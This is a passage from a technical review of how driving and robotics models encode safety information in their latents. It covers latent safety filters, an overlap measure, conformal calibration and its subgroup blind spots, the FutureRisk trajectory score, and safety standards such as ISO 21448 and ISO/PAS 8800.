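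Even for a single driver, the channel combines the gap and the time to collision, so different situations can produce the same value. Suppose the penalty is 5 divided by the gap in metres, plus 1 divided by the time to collision in seconds (the weights are invented). A driver who follows 10 m behind another car at the same speed gets 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. One who is 20 m behind and closing at 5 m/s gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The penalties are equal, although the first driver should drop back a little and the second has to brake.

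Lu and colleagues set one channel at a time to 1 and measured how much the matching score rose. The last column adds guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the generator's output with and without the latent:

| Channel | Unconditional baseline | Latent only | Latent with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.66 |
| Staying on the road | +0.06 | +0.24 | +0.61 |
| Speed | −3.33 | +3.21 | +8.15 |
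| Acceleration | +4.77 | +4.19 | +8.76 |

A higher speed score means slower driving, because the channel penalizes speed. The paper describes the baseline as close to zero on all channels, which is true only of the first two. For acceleration, the latent alone does no better than the baseline.

Steering along the safety channel works, but the effect is small. Raising the setting from 1 to 5 increases the gain only from 0.66 to 0.85. Speed and acceleration respond more strongly. Lu and colleagues expected this because every moment of a drive provides information about speed, while collisions and near misses are rare. An earlier version gave a safety label only to road users that came within fixed limits of distance or time to collision. Its gain was 0.21 ± 0.22, so it may have had no effect. Replacing the limits with a gradual decay gave more drivers a useful label.

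A rising score can also be misleading. In an early version of the model, the speed channel appeared to work six times as well as in the final one, but 76% of the steered road users had stopped. For the final safety channel, the share of stationary road users rose by only 0.9 percentage points, and the average speed of all steered road users was 97.9% of the recorded average. Lu and colleagues conclude that the steered drivers keep more distance and give way. Slowing down can be ruled out as the main cause, but the main results give only the combined safety score, so the gain could come from slightly larger gaps without any reduction in collisions.

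The score of the channel for staying on the road rose by 0.61 under the formula the researchers used for training, but fell by 0.12 when they measured driving off the road directly. Reporting collisions, distance and time to collision separately would show whether the safety channel has the same problem.

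## Safety filters: measuring what a latent has lost

If a probe finds no information about danger in a latent, we can measure how much this matters for driving by running a safety filter on that latent. A safety filter checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces it with a backup action, such as braking, if it classifies the proposed one as unsafe. If the latent does not show whether the way ahead is clear, the filter will either let some collisions happen or brake for obstacles that are not there. Most experiments with filters that work from latents use robots or very simple simulated vehicles.

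### Predicting whether a crash is still avoidable

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter on the latent of a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change under different actions. The world model's encoder turns a camera image into a latent *z*, and its predictor computes the next latent from *z* and an action. The researchers also trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier gives each latent a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative if a failure has already happened.

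The present margin is not enough, because a crash can become unavoidable before anything touches. The filter therefore uses a value *V*, the lowest margin that will ever occur if the vehicle acts as well as possible from now on:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z_a)\right\}$$

Here *z*<sub>a</sub> is the latent that the world model predicts after action *a*. Suppose the margin is the distance in metres to a stationary lorry. The ego vehicle is 12 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, so the margin is 12. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, which is 13 m more than it has. The value is therefore −13, and no action can prevent the crash.

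Since *V* appears on both sides of the equation, Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to satisfy the equation on sequences generated by the world model. In operation, the filter predicts the next latent for the proposed action and allows the action if *V* is above a small threshold. Otherwise it uses an action from a safety policy trained to keep *V* as high as possible.

### A simulated car and one fixed obstacle

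The researchers tested the filter on a car that moves at a constant 1 m/s in a square 2 m wide and can only go straight, turn left or turn right. A round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m lies in the centre. The car's position and heading are only three numbers, so the researchers could calculate on a grid exactly which states make a crash unavoidable. They compared this unsafe set with the outputs of two filters, one using the latent of an image and the car's heading, and the other using the car's true position and heading.

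| Filter works from | Unsafe but rated safe | Safe but rated unsafe | F1 score | Starts without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.987 | 246 of 250 |
| Latent | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.984 | 240 of 250 |

The two error columns are shares of all states. A perfect controller could avoid the obstacle from all 250 starts. The latent filter performs nearly as well as the filter that uses the true state, and more of its errors are overly cautious.

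This test is easy for a latent, however, because the obstacle is in the same place in every image, so the latent only has to contain the car's position and heading. The filter also depends on what the world model has learned. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model without any right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle.

Giving a safety function the information that a latent lacks is not always enough. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, trained a similar safety function on the latent of a robot arm. The arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials with one fixed obstacle and target. With random obstacles, the rate fell to 33.0%, even though the safety function received each obstacle's position and size as a separate input. Ravula and Ramesh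 attribute the drop to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles.

### Wax, rice and what a camera cannot show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests latents that lack information the safety filter needs. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With colour and thermal images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but with colour images alone it failed to in 17 of 20.

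To measure what was missing, they trained linear probes to predict from the encoded images whether the wax was too hot. They then estimated what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label each type of image removes, and got 0.221 for colour images and 0.801 for thermal ones. The gap looks much smaller in ordinary accuracy, which was 87% for colour and 97% for thermal. But when safe and unsafe images count equally, the colour probe's accuracy is only 63%.

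A third world model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the thermal images as well. The safety label was no easier to read from the encoded colour images, where the measure was 0.15. Yet the filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera. The model had probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. A filter can learn the right backup action even if the moment to use it cannot be read exactly from its latent.

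*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) points out that in driving, a single camera frame similarly does not reveal the speed of surrounding traffic, so its driving model includes 0.25 seconds of motion in every latent. In the cut-in scene, a car 12 m ahead looks the same in one frame whether it drives at 16 m/s or 24 m/s. With the ego vehicle at 20 m/s, the gap closes in the first case and grows in the second.

### What a world model has no reason to keep

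Even when an image shows a danger, the encoder may discard that information. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that predict the next latent instead of the next image. The usual training loss combines the prediction error with a term that keeps the latents spread out, so that the encoder cannot make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent.

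Both parts can reach their minimum while the encoder discards information a controller needs. Suppose a system has two quantities, one that halves at every step and one that grows by 20%. An encoder can keep only the first and rescale it to the required spread. The next latent is then perfectly predictable, but no controller that works from this latent can stop the second quantity from growing.

Toso and colleagues found signs of this when they trained such models on images of a pole balanced on a cart. A simple linear controller built on the latent failed to keep the pole up in any of ten trials. Planners that searched through many possible action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten, so the latents had kept some useful information.

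The researchers then replaced the loss term that spreads out the latents with one that trains the model to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latents of a sequence. The linear controller now succeeded every time. For linear systems, they proved that perfect reconstruction preserves every direction that the actions can reach within the sequence. This guarantee does not cover an obstacle that no action can move.

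Some encoders are designed to discard information. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) describes one that removes visual features irrelevant to the task, so that changing backgrounds and moving distractors do not affect the planner. For a car, this is safe only if the task definition covers every moving object that the car might hit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that latent world models may compress information about hazards or give different situations the same latent.

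The prediction error does not reveal such a loss. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with another cart and pole. The encoder keeps the angle and angular speed of the pole but not the position of the cart, which must stay on a track. In two runs that differed only in the cart's initial position and speed, the latents, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left it at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No monitor that receives only the latents and actions could have distinguished the two runs.

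They also trained 30 encoders with an extra loss term that made the cart's position easy to read from the latent, and 30 without it. The extra term reduced the position error from 0.139 m to 0.006 m, but the encoders trained with it had a slightly larger prediction error on average. A better indicator was how much true safety can vary among states with the same latent. With the extra term, the median estimate of this variation fell from 0.803 to 0.032, on a safety scale from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge. Calculating this estimate requires the true state, which driving logs do not always contain.

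### The overlap and its proof

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure that needs only logged actions with safety labels. A filter cannot distinguish two states with the same latent, so it must make the same decision about an action in both. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, that decision is wrong in one of them. A better classifier cannot prevent this error, but a second encoder can if the sensor data differ between the two states.

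In a log, however, no two latents are exactly equal, because their numbers vary continuously. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents into clusters and similar actions into bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action. If cell *j* holds *a*<sub>j</sub> safe and *b*<sub>j</sub> unsafe actions, the overlap is

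$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

They prove that this is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged unsafe actions:

1. The filter either accepts or refuses all the actions in a cell.
2. To accept no unsafe action, it has to refuse every cell that contains one.
3. In doing so, it refuses all the safe actions in those cells. Their share of all safe actions is the overlap, so the filter cannot refuse less.
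4. A filter that refuses only those cells accepts no unsafe action and refuses exactly this share, so the minimum can be reached.

Take a log with three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | refuse |
| C | 30 | 9 | refuse |

The filter has to refuse 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 0.6. Without the single unsafe action in cell B, it would be 0.3, so one action out of 110, which could be a labelling error, doubles the result. The overlap also treats B and C alike, although unsafe actions are far more common in C. As a log grows, more cells are likely to contain at least one unsafe action, so comparing overlaps from logs of very different sizes would be misleading.

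### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

A filter that may miss one of the ten unsafe actions in this example could accept cell B and refuse only 30 safe actions. Designers usually do allow a small miss rate, and conformal calibration is a way to choose the filter's threshold accordingly. A classifier first gives every proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses any action whose score reaches the threshold. For a miss rate of 2%, the designer proceeds as follows:

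1. Collect *n* unsafe actions that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by 0.02, round down to get *k*, and use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.

Mootz and colleagues used 598 unsafe actions, so *k* was 11. A new unsafe action from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%.

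This bound holds for any latent and any classifier, even poor ones. With a poor latent, the classifier gives some unsafe actions low scores, which lowers the threshold, so the filter refuses more safe actions. Kim and colleagues observed this with a robot that tilted an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. They calibrated two filters to let a spill happen in about 12% of cases. One used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor in the gripper, which helped show whether the bottle was full. Both filters allowed 14% of the pours when the bottle was full. When it was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

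The bound applies to each unsafe action separately. If a planner proposes 20 unsafe actions during a trip and the filter's misses are independent, a filter with a 2% miss rate has a 33% chance of accepting at least one.

### A ball in a maze and three places for the labels

Mootz and colleagues used Toso and colleagues' simulated U-shaped maze, in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. They added a block that fills one of the maze's seven free squares and changes position between episodes. The encoders receive two camera images of 64 by 64 pixels and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes and is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The log contains 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of these actions are unsafe.

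The researchers compared three designs, which use the safety labels in different places:

- **Planner latent:** The labels only train a classifier on top of a finished world model. Kim and colleagues' filters have this design, and the filter in *AnySafe* (2025), which lets a user specify the danger with an image, also works from the latent of a finished world model.
- **Jointly trained latent:** The labels help to train the world model itself. An extra loss term penalizes wrong predictions of the safety label from the latent and the action.
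- **Safety latent:** The labels train a separate encoder, and the world model stays unchanged. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) is one example, and the steps-to-violation model of Mani and colleagues also works beside the main encoder.

In every design, the same planner uses the original world model, and the filter brakes whenever it refuses an action. To test whether each latent keeps information about the block, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action. Only the block's position differs, making the action unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it makes the right decision in both scenes.

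All entries in the table are shares between 0 and 1, and the filters were calibrated for a miss rate of 2%:

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

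The planner latent retains almost no information about the block. Moving the block changes the latent by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between latents from different pairs. The filter based on this latent rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it accepted 116 actions that lead to collisions. The block is visible in the images, since the filter based on the separate encoder, which uses the same images, distinguishes the two scenes in 86% of the pairs.

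Adding the labels to the world model's training made little difference. The separate encoder roughly halved both the overlap and the share of safe actions refused. With a filter built on this encoder, the planner reached the same share of goals (0.72) as with no filter. Safety labels shape the layout of the safety latent, as they do for the contrastive embeddings described earlier, but here a filter uses the latent during operation.

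### A 2% error bound with 15% of block collisions missed

The filter on the planner latent accepts 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those that are unsafe only because of the block. The overall rate is much lower because most unsafe actions involve the walls, which never move. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 unsafe actions were due to the block, and the filter accepted 15 of these and 3 of the other 900, its overall rate would be 1.8%. For actions that are unsafe only because of the block, the filter on the jointly trained latent accepted 11.6% and the filter on the safety latent accepted 2.9%.

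Conformal calibration guarantees an error rate only on average over all the data, so it allows systematic errors in a subgroup (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which the method met its overall guarantee on images of skin lesions, but its error rate was too high for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and lower than necessary for harmless moles.

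*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to calibrate each group separately. The kind of collision an action would cause isn't known in advance, so a filter would have to use the lowest of the groups' thresholds. On the planner latent, this would make the filter reject even more of the safe actions, because it still could not determine where the block is.

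Separate calibration also needs enough examples of every kind of danger. A miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 unsafe examples per group, and a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999, because with fewer the number *k* rounds down to zero.

### How much of the difference comes from lost information

The size of the overlap depends heavily on the number of clusters. If all actions were in a single cell, the overlap would be 1 for every latent, and if every action had its own cell, it would be 0. Mootz and colleagues repeated the calculation with half and twice as many clusters:

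| Latent | 50 clusters | 100 clusters | 200 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 0.97–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Jointly trained latent | 1.00 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Safety latent | 0.52–0.54 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.37 |

The safety latent has the lowest overlap each time, so this part of the ranking is reliable. The overlap values are a poor guide to how cautious a real filter has to be. A filter that makes one decision per cell would refuse almost every safe action on the planner latent, but the trained classifier refuses only 30%. The classifier can distinguish between actions in the same cell, and it is allowed to miss 2% of the unsafe ones.

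The overlap also depends on distances, because the clustering groups nearby latents. On the jointly trained latent, moving the block changes the latent by about 1% of the typical distance between different pairs, and 98% of the scene pairs fall into a single cell. On the safety latent, the change is 88% of the typical distance. If a single direction in the jointly trained latent encodes the block, stretching the latent 80-fold along that direction would separate the scenes about as widely as in the safety latent without adding information. A high overlap can therefore mean that the latent has lost the information about the danger or that it encodes the danger only as a small difference. The scene pairs help to tell these cases apart, since the filter on the jointly trained latent separates 10% of them.

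The share of safe actions refused has a similar weakness. A classifier given the full state, including the exact position of the block, refused 25.9% of the safe actions, while one given the safety latent refused 16.1%. The full state lacks no information, so the best possible filter on it would be at least as good as the best one on the safety latent. The small classifier evidently found the safety latent easier to use because an encoder trained on the labels had already done most of the processing needed to predict them.

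A classifier that received only four numbers, the ball's position and velocity, refused 55.6% of the safe actions, while one that received the planner latent refused 30.2%. The planner latent contains practically nothing about the block, and the walls are always in the same place, so it can hardly contain more useful information than those four numbers. Most of the 25-point difference must come from how the latent encodes the position and velocity. That difference is larger than the 14-point difference between the planner latent and the safety latent, so the refusal rates alone cannot show how much information the planner latent has lost.

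### One training run and one weight for the label loss

The result for the jointly trained latent is the least certain. Mootz and colleagues trained this model and the planner's world model only once each, and the separate encoder three times. They also tried only a weight of one for the added label loss. In the cart-and-pole experiment, they gave the added loss a weight of ten, and it greatly improved what the latent kept. The comparison is loose, because that loss made the encoder preserve an exact position instead of a yes-or-no label, and the encoder's input was the true state instead of images. Still, a larger weight might well make a shared latent keep information about the block, though it could possibly make the planner's predictions somewhat worse.

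The designs differ in architecture and latent size as well as in where the labels enter. The separate encoder is a convolutional network with a latent of 20 numbers, while the other two are transformers with latents of 192. In a smaller latent, the features that matter for safety have more influence on the distances, which would lower the overlap. All the models were trained on an earlier version of the labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, but this should affect the three designs similarly.

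### More goals, but more contact with the walls

Without a filter, 37% of the episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% ended at the block. Wall contacts fell to 6% with the filter on the safety latent, 1% with the filter on the planner latent and almost none with the filter on the jointly trained latent. The last two filters had fewer contacts partly because they often stopped the ball altogether, in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal. The filter with the full state reached slightly more goals than the one on the safety latent, yet only 3% of its episodes ended at a wall. Over 150 episodes, that is four or five contacts instead of nine, a difference that could be chance.

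The refusal rates are also a poor predictor of how many goals the planner reaches. The filters on the full state and on the planner latent refused similar shares of the safe actions in the log, 25.9% and 30.2%, but the planner reached 74% of the goals with the full-state filter and 39% with the latent filter. The refusal rates were measured on random actions, which differ from those a planner proposes. A filter with access to the block's position can refuse only the actions close to it. Without the position, it probably refuses actions wherever a block might be, including on the way to the goal.

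For the same reason, the 2% bound does not cover these runs. It holds for unsafe actions drawn the same way as those used for calibration, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to planned actions for future work.

### From the maze to road traffic

A U-shaped maze with a single stationary block is much simpler than traffic, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a driving model. The problem could be smaller on the road, because other vehicles move, and representing them improves a world model's predictions more than representing a stationary block does. Stationary dangers, such as a broken-down car or a load that has fallen off a lorry, are more like the block in the maze. Like other dangers, they are rare in driving logs, which would make it hard to calibrate a filter for each type.

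Scene pairs would be easier to transfer, because they can come from a simulator. CARLA could render the same street twice, once with a broken-down car in the ego vehicle's lane and once with the car in the next lane. If the planner's latent hardly changed, the planner would output nearly the same action in both scenes. A filter with its own encoder could still brake in time, but the planner would keep outputting actions that lead into the car, and the ego vehicle might stay behind it indefinitely.

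## Checking outputs instead of latents, and what a safety case asks for

One can argue that safety analysis should judge trajectories and ignore the latent, because people get hurt by where a car drives. The earlier cases support this view, since the layout of a latent may be an accident of training and the policy may ignore what a probe finds there. Trajectories have neither problem, their positions are in metres, and the same test works for planners with completely different networks.

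The collision rate, the usual test, is crude because a car that misses a cyclist by 10 cm scores the same as one that leaves 3 m. Two recent methods try to improve on it, one by grading recorded trajectories and the other by predicting whether a vehicle will stay safe.

### FutureRisk: a formula with learned corrections

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes FutureRisk, a score from 0 to 1 for how close a trajectory came to an unsafe interaction. The score is calculated afterwards from four seconds in which everyone's movements are known, so it is not a forecast.

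For each surrounding road user, a formula first gives the time that the ego vehicle needs to stay safe:

$$\tau = t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}} + \epsilon$$

The time needed is the sum of the reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and a margin for uncertainty. In the cut-in scene, the gap closes at 4 m/s. With invented values of 1 s for the reaction time, 8 m/s² for the braking and 0.2 s for the margin, the time needed is 1.7 s. A neural network then adjusts this time for the situation by at most a factor of two, so the result lies between 0.85 s and 3.4 s. The network also sets a spread around the result.

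Another part of the network estimates when a critical event happens. This is either a collision or the first moment when one of the two road users brakes or swerves harder than in 95% of recorded moments of the same type of interaction. The score is roughly the probability that the event comes sooner than the time needed:

$$R = \sum_k F_k\, w_k$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the time needed falls in interval *k*, and *F*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the event has happened by the end of that interval. Suppose the time needed is 1, 2 or 3 s with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the event has happened by those times with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The score is 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.35. Because the formula measures time from the start of the four seconds, it gives a near miss late in the recording a lower score than the same near miss early on.

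A second learned correction can then raise or lower the log-odds of the score by up to 2, a loose limit that lets 0.35 become anything from 0.07 to 0.80. Finally, FutureRisk combines the scores for all road users as if they were independent risks. Five road users with a score of 0.2 each give a total of 0.67, so Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only in scenes with the same surrounding traffic.

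FutureRisk attributes roughly 70% of each score to the physical formula. But this calculation only compares the last correction with the score before it, which already contains the learned adjustment and the learned event times, so the formula's real share is unknown. FutureRisk checks a planner without examining the planner's latent, but it adds an opaque latent of its own. All its learned parts work from an encoding of the two road users' movements, and the numbers in that encoding have no defined meaning.

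### How well FutureRisk ranks near misses

Luo and colleagues trained FutureRisk on 4,967 trajectories from DeepAccident, a dataset with collision labels, and tested it on 1,656 others. The first column of results below is the AUROC, the probability that a trajectory with a collision gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The second column covers only trajectories without a collision and shows how well each score's ranking matches the hardest braking or swerving in the scene:

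| Score | AUROC for collisions | Correlation with evasive manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.276 |
| Time to collision, projected from current motion | 0.685 | 0.274 |
| Learned embedding of traffic conflicts | 0.662 | −0.001 |
| RSS, a set of safe-distance formulas | 0.529 | 0.363 |

FutureRisk is clearly the best at recognizing collisions, but even with access to the full four seconds, it ranks the wrong trajectory higher in about 21% of pairs. The data may explain some of these errors, since 286 of the 6,630 trajectories labelled collision-free in the whole dataset contain overlapping vehicle boxes.

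FutureRisk is meant to rank trajectories that did *not* end in a collision, but on those it does no better than a projected time to collision. It did better on a second dataset, Bench2Drive, where it reached a correlation of 0.436 without retraining, compared with 0.295 for RSS. Evasive manoeuvres are also an imperfect measure of risk, because a driver who never notices a cyclist and misses him by centimetres does not brake, so the near miss may count as harmless.

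In another test, the researchers took a recorded collision and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. FutureRisk changed smoothly, while the score based on time to collision dropped from 1 to 0 within 2 cm. But FutureRisk's changes over the 6 m add up to only 0.19, so a crash and a pass with ample clearance get fairly similar scores.

They also compared four planners on 13 to 15 clips each. VAD had a lower collision rate than UniAD but a higher average risk, 0.423 against 0.382. Nearly all of this difference comes from one clip, in which VAD came within 3.4 m of another road user and was still closing in. VAD's risk score there was 0.975, slightly higher than the 0.962 for UniAD, which crashed in the same clip. FutureRisk correctly flagged a clip that the collision rate counts as safe, but one clip is not enough to rank two planners.

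### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict from recent camera images whether a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later. They compare a direct predictor, which maps the images directly to a safety label, with a latent forecaster. The forecaster compresses each image into a latent with a variational autoencoder, predicts future latents, and classifies them as safe or unsafe. One version replaces the continuous latent with discrete codes from a learned list.

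They tested both designs on a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a pole on a cart that must stay within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical "donkey car" that must keep to its lane. The table gives F1 scores in per cent:

| System and frames ahead | Best direct predictor | Latent forecaster with discrete codes | Best other latent forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 90.2 |
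| Racing car, 120 | 80.9 | 89.4 | 78.9 |
| Racing car, 180 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 73.6 |
| Cart and pole, 10 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Cart and pole, 20 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Cart and pole, 30 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 95.2 |
| Donkey car, 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Donkey car, 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| Donkey car, 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.7 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that latent forecasting beats direct prediction over long horizons. At the longest horizon, this holds only for the racing car, and only for the version with discrete codes. On the other two systems, the best forecaster and the best direct predictor oddly tie to the second decimal place. The forecaster's lead on the racing car also shrinks from 8.5 points at 120 frames to 3.9 at 180.

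The F1 score does not show how often a predictor calls an unsafe situation safe, which is the more dangerous kind of error. At the longest horizon, even the best predictor for each system made this error in 28% to 37% of the unsafe situations.

A classifier can also fail because the forecasts look different from real images. The image classifier called 0.4% of unsafe cases safe on normal images of the racing car, but 53% on badly distorted forecasts. The researchers reduced the 53% to 7% by adapting the classifier to each image as it arrives. They make several altered copies of the image, average the classifier's answers, and adjust its weights slightly to make the average more decisive. This needs no labels, but it could also make a wrong answer more confident.

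### What the calibration guarantees

Yes-or-no safety predictions are unreliable over long horizons, so Mao and colleagues prefer to predict the probability that the vehicle stays safe. When a well-calibrated predictor gives an 80% chance of safety, the vehicle stays safe in about 80% of those cases. For one direct predictor of the racing car's safety 180 frames ahead, standard corrections reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.139 to 0.009.

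They then use conformal calibration to bound the remaining error. They sort the predictions into equally large bins, draw many random samples from each bin, and compare the average prediction in each sample with the share of cases that stayed safe. About 95% of these differences are no larger than the bound. The bound averaged 0.09 for the racing car, so a prediction of 0.80 becomes an interval from 0.71 to 0.89. On test data, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of cases.

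As with the safety filters, the guarantee holds only on average, here over a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 wide gaps, all of which end safely, and 50 narrow gaps, of which 30 do. If the predictor gives all 100 a probability of 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated, even though the true probability is 1.00 for the wide gaps and 0.60 for the narrow ones. A planner that accepts anything above 0.75 would drive into every narrow gap. The predictor can tell the two kinds apart only if its latent separates them, so the latent's completeness matters even when only the output is checked.

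### Failures that the tests do not contain

Output checks also cover only the situations that engineers test. If a planner fails in one in 10,000 cut-ins, a test with 1,000 cut-ins has a 90% chance of containing no failures. Engineers also can't learn from a clean result where to look next.

Knowledge of the latent can help engineers narrow down which output tests to run. The neuron in GTRS that links cars ahead with traffic lights suggests testing red lights with no car waiting, which engineers could do before anyone observes a failure. Similarly, the car missing from the CARLA model's decoded picture pointed to the sensor images as the cause of a crash. In both cases, an output test still has to confirm the suspicion.

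### A latent organized by body parts

Feifel's Oldenburg dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), goes further by using the structure of a latent as evidence of safety. In its motivating example, a little noise in a camera image made a leading detector miss a pedestrian right in front of the car, a failure that engineers would struggle to explain.

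Feifel's network computes a latent for each small region of the image and learns one reference vector each for head, torso, arm and leg. A region counts as "arm" if the squared distance between its latent and the arm vector is below a critical value. One loss term pulls the latents of arms towards the arm vector. Another pushes away the latents of background and other body parts that come within three times the critical distance. The distance to each reference vector therefore has a known meaning, and the body-part output depends on it by design. An earlier version with four unlabelled reference vectors also separated pedestrians from the background, but nobody could tell what each vector stood for.

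The detection itself depends much less on the body parts. Ordinary layers compute the box around each pedestrian directly from the latents, and a later check discards any box that contains no body parts. This check can remove false detections, but it doesn't help detect pedestrians that the network has missed.

To measure the structure, Feifel adapts the silhouette score, where *a* is the distance of body-part latents to their own vector and *b* is that of background latents. A strict version uses nearly the largest *a* and nearly the smallest *b*, and a lenient one uses the medians. Compared with an ordinary network, the strict score rose from −0.19 to 0.91 and the lenient score from 0.52 to 0.85. But by this definition the strict score can never exceed the lenient one, so 0.91 and 0.85 cannot both be right. Standard measures changed less, with the ordinary silhouette score rising from 0.10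 to 0.29 and the Davies–Bouldin index going from 1.61 to 1.60.

For detection, Feifel concentrates on clearly visible pedestrians within 24 m, roughly the stopping distance at 30 km/h. The table shows average miss rates over a range of confidence thresholds:

| Training and test images | Ordinary network | Body-part network |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, synthetic | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Synthetic, real | 11.74% | 9.98% |
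| Synthetic plus unlabelled real, real | – | 3.09% |
| Labelled real, real | 0.24% | – |

On synthetic images, the structure made little difference. With another encoder, the body-part network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 3.38% against 3.24%. The gain on real images is more interesting because it suggests that the body parts help the network handle unfamiliar scenes. The further fall to 3.09% came from additional training on unlabelled real images, which the ordinary network did not receive, so the structure may not be the cause. Labelled real images helped far more.

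Feifel argues that a structured latent is better evidence than a structure found afterwards, because the training aims at it and a test can confirm it. That is a fair point, but the test mainly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show whether the distances are related to missed pedestrians. One could check whether the network misses pedestrians more often when their body parts lie close to the critical distance. If so, the distance could serve as a warning while driving, and the structure would count as evidence of safety.

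### What safety standards ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The top-level claim in Feifel's safety case is that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. Miss rates for visible pedestrians support one branch of the argument, and the structured latent supports another. He marks robustness and uncertainty as open.

The established standards allow such evidence but do not require it. As Feifel explains, ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians at twilight. It requires developers to show that these "functional insufficiencies" pose no unreasonable risk. Feifel writes that existing standards do not require a network to be interpretable, but he himself counts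 a lack of interpretability as a functional insufficiency, arguing that engineers cannot eliminate errors whose causes they do not know.

Feifel finds further support in DO-178C, a standard for aviation software under which developers trace each requirement to the source code and back. Learned weights break this chain because nobody writes them. He proposes restoring part of it by tracing a requirement such as "the latent space shall be structured" to the reference vectors and loss terms that implement it. The chain still ends at the training code, so only tests can show whether the resulting weights meet the requirement.

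ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. The summary of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) describes the risk as unwanted vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies", among other causes, which fits the view that outputs are what matter. But the scope of the Swedish edition, SIS's *Road vehicles* (2025), also mentions safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing assurance claim. The standard focuses on machine learning in general and leaves out the details of methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to prescribe how a latent should be arranged.
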